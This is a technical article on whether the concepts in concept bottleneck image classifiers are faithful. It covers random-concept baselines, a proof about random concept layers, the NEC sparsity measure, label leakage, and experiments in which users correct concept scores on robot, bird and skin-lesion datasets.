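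score(class) = average over descriptions d of cos(image vector, text vector of "class, which has d")

Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and random strings of characters, and called the result WaffleCLIP. It averaged 58.57% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% for CLIP with class names alone. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions beat WaffleCLIP by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

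Every one of these phrases contains the class name, which accounts for most of the accuracy. Roth and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to averaging over many variations of the phrase, which gives a steadier estimate of what the class name stands for. A CBM does no such averaging, its designers try to keep class names out of the concepts, and its head has to learn the classes from the scores. WaffleCLIP therefore does not show that a bottleneck of random words can predict well, or explain Yan and colleagues' result.

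Without a random control, the gain from 57.34% to 58.56% would have looked like evidence that CLIP was using GPT-3's knowledge of the classes. The content of the descriptions did have some effect, since giving each class another class's list lowered average accuracy to 55.03%, below plain CLIP. Accuracy fell by almost ten points on satellite images but did not fall on birds (52.47% before the swap and 52.52% after).

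### A proof for random scores

Srivastava and colleagues explained the effect in trained bottlenecks with a theorem about a concept layer that has had no training. Take a classifier that works directly on the backbone's d features. For one class, its output is

f(z) = w · z + b

where w · z means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Now insert a bottleneck of k scores, s = Az, and fill the matrix A with independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. A head on these scores has the output

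g(s) = v · s + c

The theorem limits how far the best such head falls short of the original classifier. The proof has four steps.

1. **Merge the two layers.** Since s = Az, the head's output equals (Aᵀv) · z + c. The head therefore acts like a classifier on the features whose weights are Aᵀv, a weighted sum of the rows of A. By changing v, training can reach every set of weights that the k rows can form together, and no others.

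2. **Turn the error into a distance.** The constant c can cancel any average difference between f and g. What remains of the expected squared error is the variance of (w − Aᵀv) · z. It is at most λ × ‖w − Aᵀv‖², where λ is the largest variance that the features have in any direction and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

3. **Pick the nearest reachable weights.** The best choice under this limit is the v that brings Aᵀv as close as possible to w. The remaining gap is the part of w that is perpendicular to all k rows.

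4. **Average over the random draws.** Normal draws favour no direction, so the rows are equally likely to point anywhere. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to ‖w‖², and by symmetry each accounts for ‖w‖²/d on average, whichever perpendicular axes describe the space. If the rows span k of those axes, the other d − k contain the gap, and its expected square is (1 − k/d)‖w‖².

Together these steps give the theorem, in which E(k) is the expected squared error of the best head:

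E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

The second line holds because, with probability 1, d random rows can be combined to form any set of weights. For several classes, the errors of the separate outputs add up.

With 512 features, 256 random scores halve the upper limit on the error, and 512 reduce it to zero. Accuracy can recover before the error reaches zero, because a prediction changes only if the errors are large enough to give another class the highest score. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512.

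Real systems often have more concepts than features. The label-free ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,523 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 features, so an unrestricted head could copy the original classifier exactly even if random scores replaced the concept scores.

### A case with two features

Suppose a backbone has two uncorrelated features, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, so λ = 1. The original classifier's output for "woodpecker" is 3z₁ + 4z₂, so ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25.

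With one random concept, the error depends on which concept is drawn. If the concept's score is z₁ + z₂, the best head gives it a weight of 3.5 and outputs 3.5z₁ + 3.5z₂. This is close to the original output, with an expected squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the score is z₁ − z₂, the best weight is −0.5 and the expected squared error is 24.5. These two directions are perpendicular, and their errors average 12.5, which matches the theorem's value of (1 − 1/2) × 25.

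With two random concepts, luck no longer matters. The table shows the model applied to a photograph with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, using arbitrary names for the two concepts.

| Concept | Score formula | Score | Weight in the head | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | z₁ + z₂ | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| thunder | z₁ + 2z₂ | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | | 5.0 |

The original classifier also gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.0, and the two models agree on every other photograph, since 2(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ + 2z₂) = 3z₁ + 4z₂. The concept-based model meets the use requirement because its head takes only the two scores as input, and it meets the coverage requirement because the two contributions add up to the whole output. Yet its explanation attributes the woodpecker classification to pizza and thunder.

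The example also suggests why similar phrases did worse than random words when there were many of them. If the second score were z₁ + 1.01z₂, almost the same as the first, the head could still copy the classifier, but it would need weights of −97 and 100. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach such weights, especially if it penalizes large weights.

### When fewer random scores are enough

The theorem assumes that the features vary in all d directions. In practice, the features of trained networks tend to vary mostly in a smaller number of directions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues extended the result to this case in 2026. Suppose all the features lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions. Then m numbers y are enough to describe an image, and z = Uy for some fixed matrix U. The random scores are

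s = Az = (AU)y

If there are at least m scores, the head can solve these equations for y, rebuild z and apply the original classifier. It then matches the classifier exactly on every image, and needs only m scores instead of d. In the two-feature example, if z₂ were always twice z₁, the classifier's output would be 11z₁ and the "pizza" score would be 3z₁. The single random concept "pizza", with a weight of 11/3, would then reproduce the classifier's output.

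Features may also lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. For this case, the paper applies a known result on random projections. The number of scores needed to preserve the distances between images grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and more sharply curved surfaces need more scores. Recovering the features from a curved surface may take a non-linear head, so this version of the argument applies less directly to most CBMs, which have linear heads.

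Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea with random concept layers of increasing size on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and their synthetic shapes, training only the head. They also trained a separate linear decoder to reconstruct the features from the scores. As the layers grew, the reconstruction error fell and accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Layers trained on concepts from common sources, including GPT-3, did only slightly better than random layers of the same size.

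### Accuracy as evidence of meaning

If random scores can support an accurate prediction, then high accuracy is no evidence that a model's scores measure the concepts they are named after. Models with random layers also predict almost as well as an ordinary network, which undermines the common argument that generated concept sets must capture something relevant because models using them reach that accuracy.

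The theorem describes what a head can do with meaningless scores, but it leaves open whether a particular trained score is meaningless. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on true labels from the task's own images, the layer detected every concept correctly, and the oracle head classified every image correctly. The layer's ordinary head also classified every image correctly, but so did the heads of layers that failed the oracle test.

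The theorem also allows the head to use all k scores. In the two-feature example, the head needed both concepts, and with 512 features it may need hundreds. A head limited to a few scores per class is much less able to rebuild the features.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class:

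NEC = non-zero weights in W ÷ number of classes

To reach a chosen NEC, they train the head with a series of penalties on its weights, take the version whose NEC is closest to the target, and delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5 so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision. LM4CV's dense head connects every concept to every class, so its NEC equals its total number of concepts, and an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the whole dataset.

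The table gives the accuracy of each system at an NEC of 5. The random baseline is an untrained concept layer with 512 to 4,096 scores. LaBo and LM4CV work only with a CLIP backbone.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | LaBo | LM4CV | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 53.72% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 14.64% | 65.73% |
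| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 3.77% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | n/a | n/a | 73.15% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 3.63% | 60.38% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | n/a | n/a | 75.79% |

With the CLIP backbone, the limit largely works as intended. Random scores fall well behind most of the trained systems, though they still do far better than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time on CUB. One reason is that the head can use whichever five of the hundreds of random scores happen to suit each species. LM4CV does worse than random scores on all four datasets, because five concepts in total can't separate a hundred or a thousand classes, whatever the concepts mean.

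The accuracy gap between real and random concepts narrows when the head can use more concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a paper on arranging concepts in a hierarchy, compares systems at a much higher NEC. On CIFAR-10, with about 57 concepts per class, it reports 90.93% accuracy for LaBo and 89.20% for random concepts. On CIFAR-100, with about 184 per class, the figures are 70.98% and 68.50%. The paper's own hierarchical model uses about seven concepts per class on CIFAR-10 and reaches 91.59% with real concepts but 76.46% with random ones.

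De Santis and colleagues found the same pattern on birds, in a system that takes its concepts from patterns in a trained network. They limited the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which they define as the number of concepts that make up 95% of the total size of the contributions. At an NCC of 3 to 5, real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random words in the same pipeline. From about 10 upwards, the two were similarly accurate.

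### The bird model that lost to random scores

The last row of the table doesn't fit the idea that accuracy at a low NEC measures meaning. With a ResNet-18 backbone, accuracy at identifying birds was 68.91% using random scores and 53.51% using Label-free CBM. Averaged over six levels of NEC from 5 to 30, it was 73.44% using random scores and 69.11% using Label-free CBM.

The backbone probably explains most of this. Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the 200 species in CUB, which classifies 76.70% of the photographs correctly without a bottleneck. Such a network tends to give photographs of the same species similar features. Random weighted sums of those features are then also similar within a species, so a few of them can be enough to identify it. CLIP had no such training, and random scores on its features reached only 25.37% accuracy. ImageNet shows a smaller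 difference in the same direction, since its ResNet-50 had been trained on the ImageNet classes.

Label-free CBM was at a disadvantage for two likely reasons. Its bird model gives the head only about 210 concepts, while the random layer gives it 512 features. Label-free CBM also trains its concept scores to match CLIP's responses to phrases about birds, which can discard details that the backbone had learned for telling species apart. The random layer has no such training to make it discard those details.

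Random scores have no meaning, so their better accuracy can't come from better concepts. Accuracy at an NEC of 5 measures how much information about the class a handful of scores contain. Srivastava and colleagues argue that limiting NEC controls leakage and lets accuracy reflect useful semantic information, but on this backbone most of the leakage remained. VLG-CBM beat the random baseline by 35 points with CLIP and by only 7 with ResNet-18, although the same procedure produced its concepts in both cases.

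A fair comparison therefore needs a random baseline with the same backbone and the same NEC. Random weights skip the labelling step, so other baselines are worth having too. De Santis and colleagues ran random words through the whole pipeline and exposed the problem with VLG-CBM's class-dependent labels, which an untrained layer would not have revealed.

### What pruning shows about coverage

Although a low NEC is a poor test of whether concepts are meaningful, it helps with coverage. In the pruning test described earlier, keeping only the five largest weights for each species changed 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. It changed only 0.12% of the decisions made by VLG-CBM, which had an NEC of 5.

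Srivastava and colleagues set no limit on NEC for the three older systems in this test. One of the paper's example photographs shows how much the concepts outside the top five contributed to their decisions. For LaBo, the five largest contributions were 0.02 each, and all the other concepts together added 41.25, so a chart of the top five would have shown about 0.2% of the total. For Label-free CBM, the top five added 7.10 and the others added 4.22. For LM4CV, the other concepts contributed −171.50, which cancelled more than a third of what the top five had added.

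VLG-CBM's 0.12% is about seven of the roughly 5,800 test photographs. It is not exactly zero because an NEC of 5 is an average, and the model uses more than five concepts for a few species. For those species, pruning removed weights that the model had been using.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the model more than is needed to keep explanations short. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, even if a class includes very different pictures, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. NCC counts the concepts that matter for each image, so a class can have many concepts as long as few of them contribute much to any one prediction. On a dataset with seven types of skin lesion, their model used 47 concepts and reached 72.75% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.38% accuracy at an NEC of 5.

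The looser limit also gives a weaker guarantee of coverage. An explanation can include 95% of the total size of the contributions and still omit the ones that decided the prediction. If the listed concepts put two species only 0.2 points apart, unlisted contributions of 0.5 can reverse their order.

### Why a sparse head does not secure meaning

NEC counts entries in W, the weights of the head. Whether "red beak" measures red beaks depends on A, the weights of the concept layer, and on the name given to each row. If a designer swaps the labels "red beak" and "long tail" in a finished model, the predictions, accuracy, NEC and pruning test result all stay the same. At most one of the two versions can have the right names, so these numbers don't measure whether the names are right.

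Sparsity makes it harder for a head to combine many meaningless scores, but a single score can still contain the whole answer. Suppose a designer takes the ResNet-18 that recognises 200 species and builds a bottleneck with 200 concepts, where each concept's score is the network's own output for one species. The head gives each species a weight of 1 on its own concept. This model has an NEC of 1 and the full 76.70% accuracy. Each explanation has one reason, which accounts for the entire decision, and the pruning test changes nothing. The designer can name the concepts "pizza" and "thunder" or "red beak" and "long tail", and the explanations would be equally false, although the second pair of names would make them much more convincing.

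Real systems don't copy the class outputs this directly, but training can push them towards doing so, as VLG-CBM's class-dependent labels do. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since random words still predict far better than chance in their system.

Short explanations can also be poor. When Srivastava and colleagues limited the older systems to an NEC of 5, the hidden contributions mostly disappeared, but wrong and unhelpful reasons remained. LaBo supported one prediction with the statement that a "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom". LM4CV explained every bird with the same five concepts, one of which compares the tail with those of "other pelican species". In one example from De Santis and colleagues, VLG-CBM correctly identified a great grey shrike after they had made its labels independent of the class, and its third-largest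 reason was "NOT large black spider".

In a survey by Srivastava and colleagues, crowd workers compared the top five reasons from VLG-CBM with those from Label-free CBM for 200 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the two were equally reasonable, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33. The workers saw only the concept names and the picture, so the survey measured plausibility.

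## What happens when a user corrects the concepts

If a model bases its predictions on its concept scores, and each score measures the concept it is named after, replacing a wrong score with the right value should usually improve the prediction. Such a correction, called an intervention, therefore tests faithfulness, and it can reveal faults that don't affect accuracy. For example, swapping the labels "red beak" and "long tail" in a trained model leaves every prediction unchanged, but a user who then corrects "red beak" changes the score for the tail, which is likely to make the prediction worse.

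The test covers different parts of the model depending on how many concepts the user corrects. Once a user has replaced every score in a plain CBM, the prediction depends only on the supplied values and the head, not on the image. Full correction therefore tests the head with correct concept values, whereas the oracle-head test of Schmalwasser and colleagues passed the model's own scores to the correct rule. A head with sensible weights can pass the full-correction test even if the concept layer detects nothing. When the user corrects only a few concepts, the head still uses the model's own scores for the rest, so the result depends on both the concept layer and the head.

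*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) supplies correct concept values in one run and incorrect ones in another. If information about the label bypasses the concepts and still reaches the head, correct values should help less and incorrect values should do less damage. According to the paper, this test measures how responsive a model is to its concepts and does not directly measure leakage.

The corrections must not reveal the correct class. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck and tests corrections by adding the top-ranked concept for the image's true class to the caption. Accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified classes rose by 12 to 14 points, but only someone who already knew the class could have chosen that concept. *Chat-CBM* (2025) has a similar problem, because it uses a language model to choose the edits and shows that model the correct class.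 It describes direct correction of models with generated concepts as nearly infeasible, because a user would have to search hundreds or thousands of concepts.

### What counts as the true value of a score

If the head takes probabilities, a user who sees a red beak sets "red beak" to 1. Many heads take unbounded scores instead, so no number clearly means "present". In their bird models, Koh and colleagues set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores and an absent one to the 5th. They called this ad hoc and suspected that it made corrections less effective. A version of the joint model whose head took probabilities responded better to correction, but it got 22.4% of species wrong before any correction, compared with 19.9% for the version that took scores.

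The rule of setting a confirmed concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores is harder to justify for similarity scores, such as those in Label-free CBM. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images show a red beak, and those 20 have the highest "red beak" scores. The 95th percentile is roughly the 50th-highest score, which belongs to an image without a red beak. A user who confirms a red beak in one of the 20 would therefore lower that image's score.

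*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several ways of indicating to the model which concepts an image contains, and shows how much the choice of value matters in a system with generated concepts. In the table, a "strong score" is the 90th percentile of the model's positive scores.

| Change to the scores | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Replace all scores with 1 (present) or 0 (absent) | 49.4% | 58.6% |
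| Keep the scores of present concepts, set the rest to 0 | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| Add half a strong score to each present concept | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Add two strong scores to each present concept | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Add half a strong score to randomly reassigned concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The same information about an image can thus raise accuracy by five points or lower it by 32. Scale explains only part of this difference, since accuracy on ImageNet still falls by 31 points when the present concepts keep their original values (third row). This is probably because the labels miss many concepts that are in the picture.

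The gains in the fourth row are weaker evidence than they seem that the scores measure the named concepts. The concept labels depend on the image's class, as in VLG-CBM, so raising the scores of concepts labelled present pushes the prediction towards the right class whatever those scores measure. Reassigning the concepts at random removes both this class information and the concepts' meaning, so the last row does not show which of the two produced the gains.

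### Glorps and Drents

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided many of these problems by inventing a task whose rule they knew. A model looks at a small picture of a robot, 32 pixels wide, and decides whether it is a Glorp or a Drent. The robots differ in nine body parts, and eight of them determine the type through a score:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

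Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if it doesn't. A robot with a score of 0.5 has an 89% chance of being a Glorp, and any other positive score puts the chance above 99%. Negative scores favour Drents in the same way. Both types are equally common, so guessing is right half the time. A model that knew every feature would be right 99% of the time, and an ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

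The team trained models on five concept sets:

- The true concepts are seven of the body parts in the rule. Elbows affect the label but are not on the list.
- The discovered concepts are the ones a person would list after seeing only the training robots. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and the training robots have only six of them. This set has a separate concept for each of the six and none for "pointy feet".
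- The CLIP-labelled concepts have the same names as the discovered ones, but CLIP supplies the training labels.
- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the fourth set.
- The fifth consists of single words ranked by CLIP.

They also compared four architectures, starting with the plain CBM. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a learned vector instead of one number, so it can also encode other information. ProbCBM uses probability distributions over such vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts it from the concepts.

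Corrections come from three sources: the true labels, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is given a larger picture of the robot. The procedure corrects up to one, up to three, or all of a robot's concepts, but only for robots where it estimates more than a 20% chance that a correction will change the prediction.

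The table shows accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept of the selected robots with its true label.

| Concept set | Plain CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| CLIP-labelled | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
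| Written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
| Single words from CLIP | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

Every architecture improved with the true concepts, and the plain CBM overtook the ordinary network. None improved with the three automated sets. The plain CBM with CLIP's labels ended up barely better than chance. The list of concepts did not cause this, because the plain CBM reached 85.7% with the discovered concepts, which have the same names.

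In the first column, the model changes along with the concepts. For the automated sets, Skirzyński and colleagues used Label-free CBM instead of the standard CBM and corrected its scores with the percentile rule. Each of the other three columns uses the same architecture throughout. ProbCBM and ECBM still lost between 8 and 14 points, so the switch to Label-free CBM cannot explain the whole pattern. The CEM hardly changed because the procedure selected only about 5% of its robots, and even among those, accuracy fell slightly.

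### Giving a model its own answers

To find out why true labels did harm, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. For example, if the model had put the probability of a round head above 0.5, the "correction" was that the head is round. These corrections therefore added no new information about the robot. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the selected robots only, averaged over the three limits on the number of corrections.

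| Concept set | Plain CBM, own answers | Plain CBM, true labels | CEM, own answers | CEM, true labels | ProbCBM, own answers | ProbCBM, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| CLIP-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 | −17.1 | −15.3 |
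| Single words from CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 | −17.0 | −15.2 |

On the automated sets, replacing the scores with a model's own answers did about as much damage as replacing them with the true labels. The damage must therefore come largely from the replacement itself rather than from the values supplied. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage, meaning that the exact scores carry information beyond yes or no and that any correction erases this information.

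The two identical pairs of figures for Label-free CBM raise doubts about the last two rows. The figures would match like this if the "true" labels for the concepts in those rows agreed with the model's own answers nearly everywhere. The robot generator determines the true labels for knees and antennae, but not for every phrase a language model might write. If the labels did agree, these rows show the effect of rounding a score and reveal little about the effect of correcting a wrong one.

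The control also leaves open the explanation that the head is receiving values absent from its training. Suppose a head gives "round head" a weight of 3 and "antennae" a weight of 1, and calls a robot a Glorp if the total is positive. For one robot the scores are 0.2 and −1.5, so the total is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the model predicts a Drent. The score of 0.2 already counts as "present", but when a user confirms that answer, the correction replaces the score with the 95th percentile for "round head". If that is 1.6, the total rises to 4.8 − 1.5 = 3.3, and the prediction flips. The flip would occur whether the 0.2 contained leaked information about the robot's type or only meant that the robot's head was hard to make out. In the second case, the correction replaced uncertainty with certainty, using a score that rarely occurs alongside such a low score for "antennae".

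Retraining the head on the rounded values would help distinguish the two explanations, because a new head could adapt to an unfamiliar scale but could not recover information lost in rounding.

Some of the benchmark's other results suggest that the scale of the replacement scores causes the drop in accuracy. In a second version of the task, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. Label-free CBM was right 87.5% of the time with each of the three automated sets, so it almost certainly called every robot a Glorp. A model that always gives the same answer doesn't depend on leaked information for its accuracy, so erasing leakage cannot explain why correcting at most one concept per robot lowered accuracy to between 57.6% and 62.6%. The replacement scores must have pushed the head's total past a threshold that the original scores almost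 never crossed.

### Skin lesions and birds

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real datasets, Derm7pt and CUB. Derm7pt contains images of skin lesions that clinicians have labelled for seven concepts. For CUB, they used the first 25 species and each photograph's original labels instead of the majority vote.

| Dataset and model | No correction | One concept at most | A few concepts | All concepts |
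|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, human labels | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% (up to 5) | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, Label-free CBM | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.2% (up to 5) | 68.8% |
| CUB, human labels | 39.6% | 43.6% | 42.5% (up to 10) | 70.6% |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.3% (up to 10) | 44.5% |

The bird results favour leakage, since the scores seem to contain information about the species that the true attributes lack. Label-free CBM identified 84.8% of the birds without those attributes, while a head trained on the attributes identified 70.6% when given them. Errors in the human labels could account for some of the difference, and the figures come from a single training run.

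Leakage explains the skin results less well. Accuracy fell by about ten points after a few corrections, then nearly recovered once all seven concepts were corrected. If corrections did harm by erasing leaked information, correcting all seven should have done the most harm. A mixture of exaggerated and ordinary scores may cause a classification head to make more errors than scores that are all exaggerated in the same way. However, accuracy would also recover if the fully corrected model just predicted the more common diagnosis.

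Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary between datasets. A better way of entering corrections would help with the scale problem but not with leakage. Whichever cause is responsible, a doctor who enters a true statement about the lesion into the current model gets a less reliable diagnosis.

Deleting concepts is a simpler test that needs no true values. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) examined the concepts that two CIFAR-10 models used in favour of each class and set the contributions of the clearly irrelevant ones to zero. Removing 13 concepts from a linear CBM reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while removing five from the paper's own model reduced its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. More than a tenth of the linear model's accuracy therefore depended on concepts that a person would reject as reasons. The second model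 lost less accuracy partly because it had fewer such concepts to remove.

### The foot shape that nobody listed

Corrections also fail when the concept that matters is not on the list. In the robot test set, 40% of the robots have a foot shape that never appeared in training. All six foot concepts in the discovered set are false for these robots, whether their feet are pointy or flat.

Suppose two robots each have a closed mouth, a round body and, apart from their feet, none of the other features. Their foot shapes did not appear in training. One has pointy feet, so its score is 6 + 6 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, and it is a Glorp. The other has flat feet and a score of −4.5, so it is a Drent. Because their true concept values are identical, a fully corrected plain CBM must give both the same answer and get one of them wrong.

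After full correction, the plain CBM correctly classified 77% of the robots with unseen feet and 92% of the others. With the true concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%. The missing concept kept the model's accuracy about two percentage points below the ordinary network's, however many corrections it received.

The other three architectures let information from the image bypass the listed concepts, so they might have recovered the foot shape, but with perfect corrections none of them beat the ordinary network either. The CEM's foot vectors did contain the shape. A simple classifier trained on the vectors for robots with unseen feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar robots reached only 30% to 90% on the unseen ones, depending on the training run. The missing concept was in a form that a head trained on familiar feet could not use, so leaked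 information does not automatically make up for an incomplete list.

### When a language model makes the corrections

Hiring experts to check concepts is expensive, so designers may want a language model to check the concepts as well as generate them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right about 80% of the time on the true and discovered concepts, as often as the simulated expert. But the expert's corrections gave the plain CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave only 11%.

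The difference came from one concept, knees. Knees are barely visible in the small pictures, so the concept detector guessed at them, and the procedure selected them for correction more often than any other concept. The language model also guessed, and was right half the time. Its errors were therefore concentrated where correction was most needed, while the expert's were spread evenly. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees and changed nothing else, the results reversed. With the true concepts and at most one correction per robot, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert and rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections are.

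The worst result came when one language model wrote the concepts and another corrected all of them. The accuracy of Label-free CBM fell from 72.7% to 41.1%, well below chance.

A reasonable design choice can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. A designer might force the knee concept's weight in the head to zero because the detector can't recognise knees. This made the model more accurate before corrections. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, instead of about eight, and the corrected model was less accurate than one that had kept the weight.

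### The case for keeping some leakage

If leakage makes corrections fail, one remedy is to remove it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises leakage in training, and its models become steadily more accurate as a user corrects more groups of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues against making removal the goal. The dispute is unresolved, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) has since addressed it.

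He argues that concept sets are incomplete because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Generated lists do not solve this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concepts leave out something relevant, a model can be fully accurate only by getting the missing information from the image some other way. People often care more about accuracy than about explanations, so they may not use a strictly leak-free model. He therefore thinks it is sensible to aim to control where the extra information goes.

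He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation Ĉᵢ must split into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainders R together hold everything relevant that the true concepts C miss:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localization, is that the overwritten part tells the head as much about the label as the true concept would, given everything else:

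I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i stands for all concepts except i. A user can then correct C̄ᵢ without destroying the extra information in R.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective. For each training image, the procedure sets every concept to its true value, lets the head predict the label from these values and the remainders, and penalises the error. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves the first condition as far as the model allows. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once C and R are known:

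H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C). That quantity can't exceed I(Y; X | C), because the model computes R from the image. The proof assumes that interventions overwrite only the concept's own part. The second condition rests on a hypothesis instead, which is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the values an intervention supplies is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

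### A leaky model that responds to correction

To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga made CUB incomplete by keeping only 7 of its 28 attribute groups, which contain 22 concepts. The main example is a hybrid CBM, whose head receives the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers computed from the image. Without the new training term, models of this kind barely responded to corrections on the incomplete set. With the term, the hybrid improved as the number of corrections grew.

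Before any correction, the model identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) with the same concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the CBM's, with an average area under the ROC curve of 93.65% against 93.90%. After several corrections, the model was more accurate than the CBM was with all of the CBM's concepts corrected.

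The two heads also weighted the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

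These results refute the claim that a leaky model cannot respond to correction. They support a narrower conclusion about Label-free CBM and similar systems, because the hybrid's extra information is in numbers that no user edits. Those numbers are a side channel by the definitions used here, and the named scores can stay free of the extra information. In Label-free CBM, the extra information has to be in the named scores, where a correction overwrites it. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, corrections succeed only if the leaked information survives them. On an animal dataset with 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs with a single probability per concept became less accurate with the first corrections, even with the new training term. His account therefore predicts failures like those in the robot benchmark.

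In another experiment, he took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its internal numbers to the 22 concepts, and trained it with the new term but without any penalty for wrong concept scores. The network learned to respond to corrections, but its own values for those numbers, with an average ROC area of 80.79%, matched the concepts much less well than the hybrid's did. A head can therefore learn to use the true values a user supplies even when the scores it normally receives are poor measures of the concepts. Improvement under correction is necessary for a faithful explanation, but it doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model can be trained to show it.

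### Whether a user can reconstruct the decision

Critics of leakage object that a user who sees only the concept scores cannot work out how the model reached its decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of every CBM with an incomplete concept set, since even a leak-free one "cannot fully explain" its predictions. He argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from a model that is wrong half the time.

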